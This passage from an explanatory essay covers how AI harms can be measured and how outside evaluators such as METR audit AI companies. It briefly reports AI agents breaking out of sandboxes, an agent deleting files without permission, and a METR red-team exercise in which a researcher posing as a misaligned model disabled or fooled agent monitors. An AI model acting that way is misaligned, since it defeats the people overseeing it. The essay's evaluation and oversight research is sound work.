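With a margin of 15%, the same data would have failed. Choosing the margin means judging how much the saved work is worth. A 20% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women, and a health service short of radiologists might accept that risk when its best estimate is that the rate will fall. Kalra and Paddock point out that regulators could treat self-driving cars similarly. If society expected the cars to be better than human drivers but would accept slightly worse ones, a company would need fewer miles to pass.

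The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret. Screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. That is 1.4 more, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared before the next screening. Some might have become dangerous later, but others might never have caused harm, and finding those also raises the sensitivity. According to the European Cancer Prevention Organization's position paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

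The way the trial was run gives good reason to trust its figures. The researchers set the main measure and margin in the protocol, and their funding came from the Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the government. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no drop in cancer detection and a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. If AI had been missing cancers that radiologists normally find, the researchers could have noticed long before the final result.

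Software changes are a problem here too. The trial used version 1.7 of its AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. A hospital that installs the newer version will send a different set of mammograms to two radiologists, so the trial's exact figures will no longer apply there. A new location can matter as much as a new version. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers got good results when they tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms, but when they ran it at 12 working sites, the images differed enough that they had to reset its threshold.

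### What made these harms measurable

Waymo and the Swedish researchers could measure safety because they had a defined harm, a count of how often it could have happened, a comparison group, and enough events to tell the groups apart. General-purpose AI models meet these conditions for some harms but not for others:

| | Driverless taxis | Breast screening | Common harms from AI models | Catastrophes |
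|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined harm | Injury or airbag deployment | Interval cancer | Possible for many, such as deleted files | Possible, as in California's law |
| Count of exposures | Miles | Women screened | Conversations or agent sessions | Unclear |
| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same areas | Women randomly assigned to standard care | Users randomly given another version | None |
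| Enough events | Yes, except for deaths | Only just | Often | No |

Measuring outcomes is most promising for common harms. Suppose an AI agent deletes a file without permission in one session out of 10,000, and a company wants to know whether a new safeguard halves that rate. The company could apply the safeguard to a random half of two million sessions. If the safeguard does halve the rate, the company would expect about 50 deletions with it and 100 without. Chance would usually change the difference by about 12 in either direction, so a gap of 50 would be clear. Anthropic's contractors produced about two million exchanges every five days, so a large company would have enough sessions.

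Harm that happens after the conversation is harder to count. Waymo's sensors record a crash, but an AI company doesn't see whether a user took the wrong dose of a medicine. Researchers would have to follow up with users who consent, or run trials that measure what people do, as the 2025 laboratory trial did with biology novices. They would also have to choose what to compare the model with, because someone without a chatbot might have asked a doctor, used a search engine or done nothing.

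Outsiders also lack the records to calculate an incident rate for AI agents. Waymo must report even minor injuries and voluntarily publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate its crashes per mile. California officials did not consider even the Hugging Face attack reportable under the state's AI law, and the law doesn't require companies to publish how many sessions their agents run. AI companies could voluntarily publish their incident and session counts, and legislators could require reports of less serious incidents.

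These methods don't work for catastrophes. Suppose a company claims that its models have less than a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. By the rule of three, it would need 3,000 years without one to support the claim from its record alone. Twelve equally safe companies pooling their records would still need 250 years, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout, although companies now replace their models every few months. There is also no world without AI to serve as a comparison group.

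Road safety researchers partly make up for the small number of deaths by counting serious injuries and reconstructing past accidents. Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Anthropic's replays of its models' break-ins resemble this method, and AI companies could also count attempts to cross a sandbox boundary as Waymo counts injuries. But while decades of crash records show roughly how many serious injuries occur for each road death, nobody knows the ratio of break-ins to AI catastrophes. A company that halved its break-ins therefore could not conclude that it had halved the risk of catastrophe.

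## Outside evaluators and their access to companies

Waymo's crash figures are easier to believe because a regulator receives reports of the same crashes and can investigate them. No American agency routinely receives the full evidence behind an AI company's safety claims. The public therefore relies on outside evaluators, who depend on the companies for access to that evidence.

People use the word "audit" for several different jobs, and the difference matters. For example, the biology classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms did not run for eleven months. A tester sends a model questions or attacks and records the results. One who attacked the public product during those months would have learned how strong the classifiers were, but nothing about the platforms. A reviewer asks whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence. One who read the February 2026 risk report could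 have found every step reasonable, because Anthropic had not thought of the platforms as a source of risk.

Auditing, in the strict sense, means checking whether a company does what it claims to do. An auditor who had compared Anthropic's traffic with its classifiers' records would probably have noticed the gap.

An outside evaluator may both review a company's evidence and run its own tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's research abilities mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Even a thorough test of a model can miss the effect of the software around it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made this point at a conference in October, saying that better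 software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### A proposal for auditing AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed that independent experts use non-public information to check AI companies' safety and security claims. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret and many of the others take expertise to interpret. The auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as chatbot addiction. They would examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally and how its managers make decisions about safety.

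Audits can differ widely in how much the auditor takes on trust, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They consider this the highest level anyone reaches today and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. A first-level audit could find mistakes in the evidence the company provides, but it couldn't rule out that the company had omitted something, deliberately or by accident.

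At the second level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach this level soon. An auditor with server records and access to engineers would have had a good chance of finding Anthropic's unprotected platforms, so if such an auditor found no problems, an accidental gap of that size would be unlikely. But if the company still chooses which records to provide, a dishonest one could withhold some.

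Third-level auditors would make even fewer assumptions and examine the full range of a company's systems, processes and risks. They should then be unlikely to miss honest mistakes, and a company hiding something would have to fool people who check most things for themselves. Only at the fourth level could auditors rule out deception serious enough to affect their conclusions. They would have to establish, for example, that a company wasn't training another model on undisclosed computers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level. Some of the missing tools are technical, such as a practical way to prove which model produced an answer.

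An auditor's access could extend to a model's internal workings, its training, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues would match this access to the level of the audit. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team might read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might also summarise material too sensitive to share directly, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

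They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a measurement of Claude Fable 5's biology classifier would have lapsed when Anthropic retrained the classifier. Auditors would periodically review what changes slowly, such as governance, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated checks for settings that can change overnight. Such a check might have found the contractors' platforms within days.

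To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Some of the proposal's 48 authors, including three at METR, work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain work and influence from it. This is a reason to examine the proposal's details closely, but it doesn't affect the argument that a company shouldn't evaluate itself.

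### What happens after a bad finding

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to outsiders' findings. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports, containing 1,120 distinct findings, that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of the companies' own policies.

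Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. In 154 of those cases (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding.

The strict definition makes the 86% hard to interpret. A company that repaired a filter after reading an evaluator's report, but didn't announce it, would count as not having responded. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154 problems, the true share with a response would be 57% rather than 14%, and the public record would be the same. The study is therefore much better evidence that companies don't disclose their responses than that they don't respond. Still, outsiders can't check whether a repair works if they don't know about it.

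The researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings and checking fixes could make companies' responses more consistent. Road safety has such a procedure, as the regulator's inquiry into Waymo's school bus update shows.

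### METR's desks at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. This role is much closer to auditing than most of METR's earlier work.

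Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace, and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment staff have. Anthropic chose METR for the job. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

METR can publish its findings without a veto, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require METR to redact sensitive information in categories they both know in advance, and Anthropic decides whether a particular fact belongs in one of them. METR cannot stop a release, so its influence comes mainly from its freedom to object in public.

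Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's evaluators will attack new models, test safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it says pooled or government money would be better and that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product.

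This fits poorly with the standard Anthropic set out a month later, under which evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A very large consulting company might easily survive losing one client, but the team doing the evaluations might not. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

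METR's terms have varied considerably from one project to the next:

| Project | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four companies, February to March 2026 | The most capable internal models, their written reasoning and other non-public information | Could redact its own information or leave silently, but had no right to approve the report |
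| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Test scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit METR's text, which METR then signed off |
| Review of the argument about misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Could redact non-public information |
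| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's risk staff | Can require redactions in set categories, but cannot veto |

The terms didn't improve steadily. Anthropic had less control over the spring pilot than over the October misalignment review, which Jurkovic and colleagues wrote under older terms. METR's right to disclose redactions in the November assessment is a modest improvement, but it may be the most valuable one. Readers may never learn what a company changed when it edited a text, but if a redaction is disclosed, they know that evidence is missing.

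METR allowed any company in the pilot to withdraw at any point before approving the release of its information. This option to leave silently is a bigger problem than it may seem, because readers know only that four companies took part. If a fifth had joined, seen an embarrassing draft and left, the published report could have looked the same.

### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. Gyges published the critique a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms.

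The first complaint is about personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges says that the rules for accountants would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic. An accountant who has lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

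Gyges also objects to METR's funding. Free use of a model is worth money, even if METR would never sell it. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits this can't be proved.

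The funding argument is the weakest part of the critique. A grant that passes through another organisation gives an investor far less influence than a fee gives a client. According to METR's *Updates*, METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, about seven times the RAND grant. This makes METR less dependent on any one grant, although donors who know each other may overlook the same problems.

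The complaint about staffing is more serious. Gyges puts METR at about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic. The assessment of Anthropic's research speed took about half a year's work for one person. That was enough to investigate one question well, but not to check every claim in a risk report, let alone the systems behind those claims, so METR has to choose what to check.

Gyges is most persuasive on the last point, that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but examiners work for the government and a bank can't remove them. METR, which depends on companies for access, wrote in its account of the pilot that it needs strong working relationships with them, and that this influenced both the silent exit option and its reluctance to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out an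 unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stated that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Leaving out a claim that the evidence doesn't support is ordinary good practice. Avoiding comparisons between companies is worse for readers, because a company whose monitoring is much worse than its competitors' has less reason to improve if nobody knows.

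METR's record nevertheless shows that a limited evaluator can find and publish facts that are unfavorable to a company. METR revealed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no, and that the company's private estimate of its research speed was less reassuring than its public one. Collecting material for METR also led Anthropic to find a break-in that its own search had missed.

The best example is from early 2026, when a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a misaligned model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). However, the researcher had the advantage of planning in private. METR believes the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, and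 concludes that current models would find it very hard to do the same. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in a similar exercise.

These successes are good evidence that METR does competent work and reports awkward facts. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if METR found something that could force Anthropic to withdraw its best model, since no such case has come up.

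### Publish first or verify first?

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to verify companies' claims about loss of control, partly because the claims are vague. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that test.

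Cotra therefore proposes that investigators work more like scientists than auditors. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for many kinds of evidence, and publish as much of it as they could. Outsiders would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could disagree with the investigators' judgement.

She expects companies to benefit too. Their researchers already read one another's system cards and risk reports, but seldom find enough detail to copy a useful method. Sharing the details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult, so publishing them is often more practical. Public evidence would also let other scientists weigh in. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster progress, so they might prefer stricter standards.

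Brundage and colleagues disagree with her about the order and want audits to begin now. Each position makes sense for different claims. Nobody can verify Anthropic's statement that the risk of catastrophe is "low" while the company leaves the word undefined. But an auditor could check today whether a classifier ran on all of last month's traffic, or what share of its agents' work a company's monitors read. These checks don't require a mature science of misalignment, and the kinds of errors they look for have already caused failures.

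Publishing as much as Cotra wants could expose trade secrets. She wants enough detail for one company to copy another's safety methods, but Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment because it might help competitors move faster. A company can often publish results about its safeguards without revealing sensitive methods. It could report that its monitor caught 40 of 100 staged attempts at sabotage, and explain how it chose the attempts, without publishing instructions for the 60 that succeeded. This is harder for research speed, where the result may itself reveal the method. Cotra accepts that redactions will limit what investigators can publish. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but didn't include its prompts or code.

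Giving more people access also creates security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

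METR (2026) explained in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions make leaks less likely but also leave fewer colleagues able to check the work. A company with several embedded evaluators has to trust the security of each one. That is a good reason to keep the most dangerous material on the company's premises, where evaluators can read it but not take it away, but not a good reason to withhold a failure rate.

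### Rules the company didn't write

Even an independent auditor with complete access needs a standard to apply. Suppose a customer pays a software company $50 million in advance for a five-year subscription. If the company's own rule is to count revenue when the money arrives, it will report $50 million this year. Normal accounting standards would spread the revenue over the five years, at $10 million a year. An auditor who checked the accounts only against the company's rule would find every number accurate and approve the $50 million figure.

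Independent standards did not prevent large accounting frauds, including Enron's, so in 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can punish them. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, which makes it especially important that neither the companies nor the auditors write the rules.

AI evaluators mostly lack such rules. An auditor could have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex only if someone other than OpenAI had the authority to decide what the company's framework required.

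Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They also propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Cotra's objection applies here too, because AI researchers don't agree on how to measure misalignment, whereas accountants largely agree on what revenue is. The first standards could cover simpler matters, such as how to count incidents and agent sessions, or what a company must disclose when it redacts a report.

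Hadfield and Clark propose going further than auditing by requiring each AI company to hire a licensed private regulator. The regulator would write detailed rules, inspect the company and enforce compliance. The government would check the results against an outcome it had chosen, such as a maximum rate of injuries, and could withdraw the regulator's licence. The regulators could also pay enough to attract experts whom a government office might struggle to hire.

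The obvious danger is that companies would choose the most lenient private regulator. The government could detect this where harm is common enough to measure. If driverless taxis overseen by one regulator injured twice as many people per mile as those overseen by another, crash records would soon show the difference. Catastrophes are so rare that a careless regulator and a careful one could have identical records for years. The government would then have to judge their methods directly, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped the regulators would provide.
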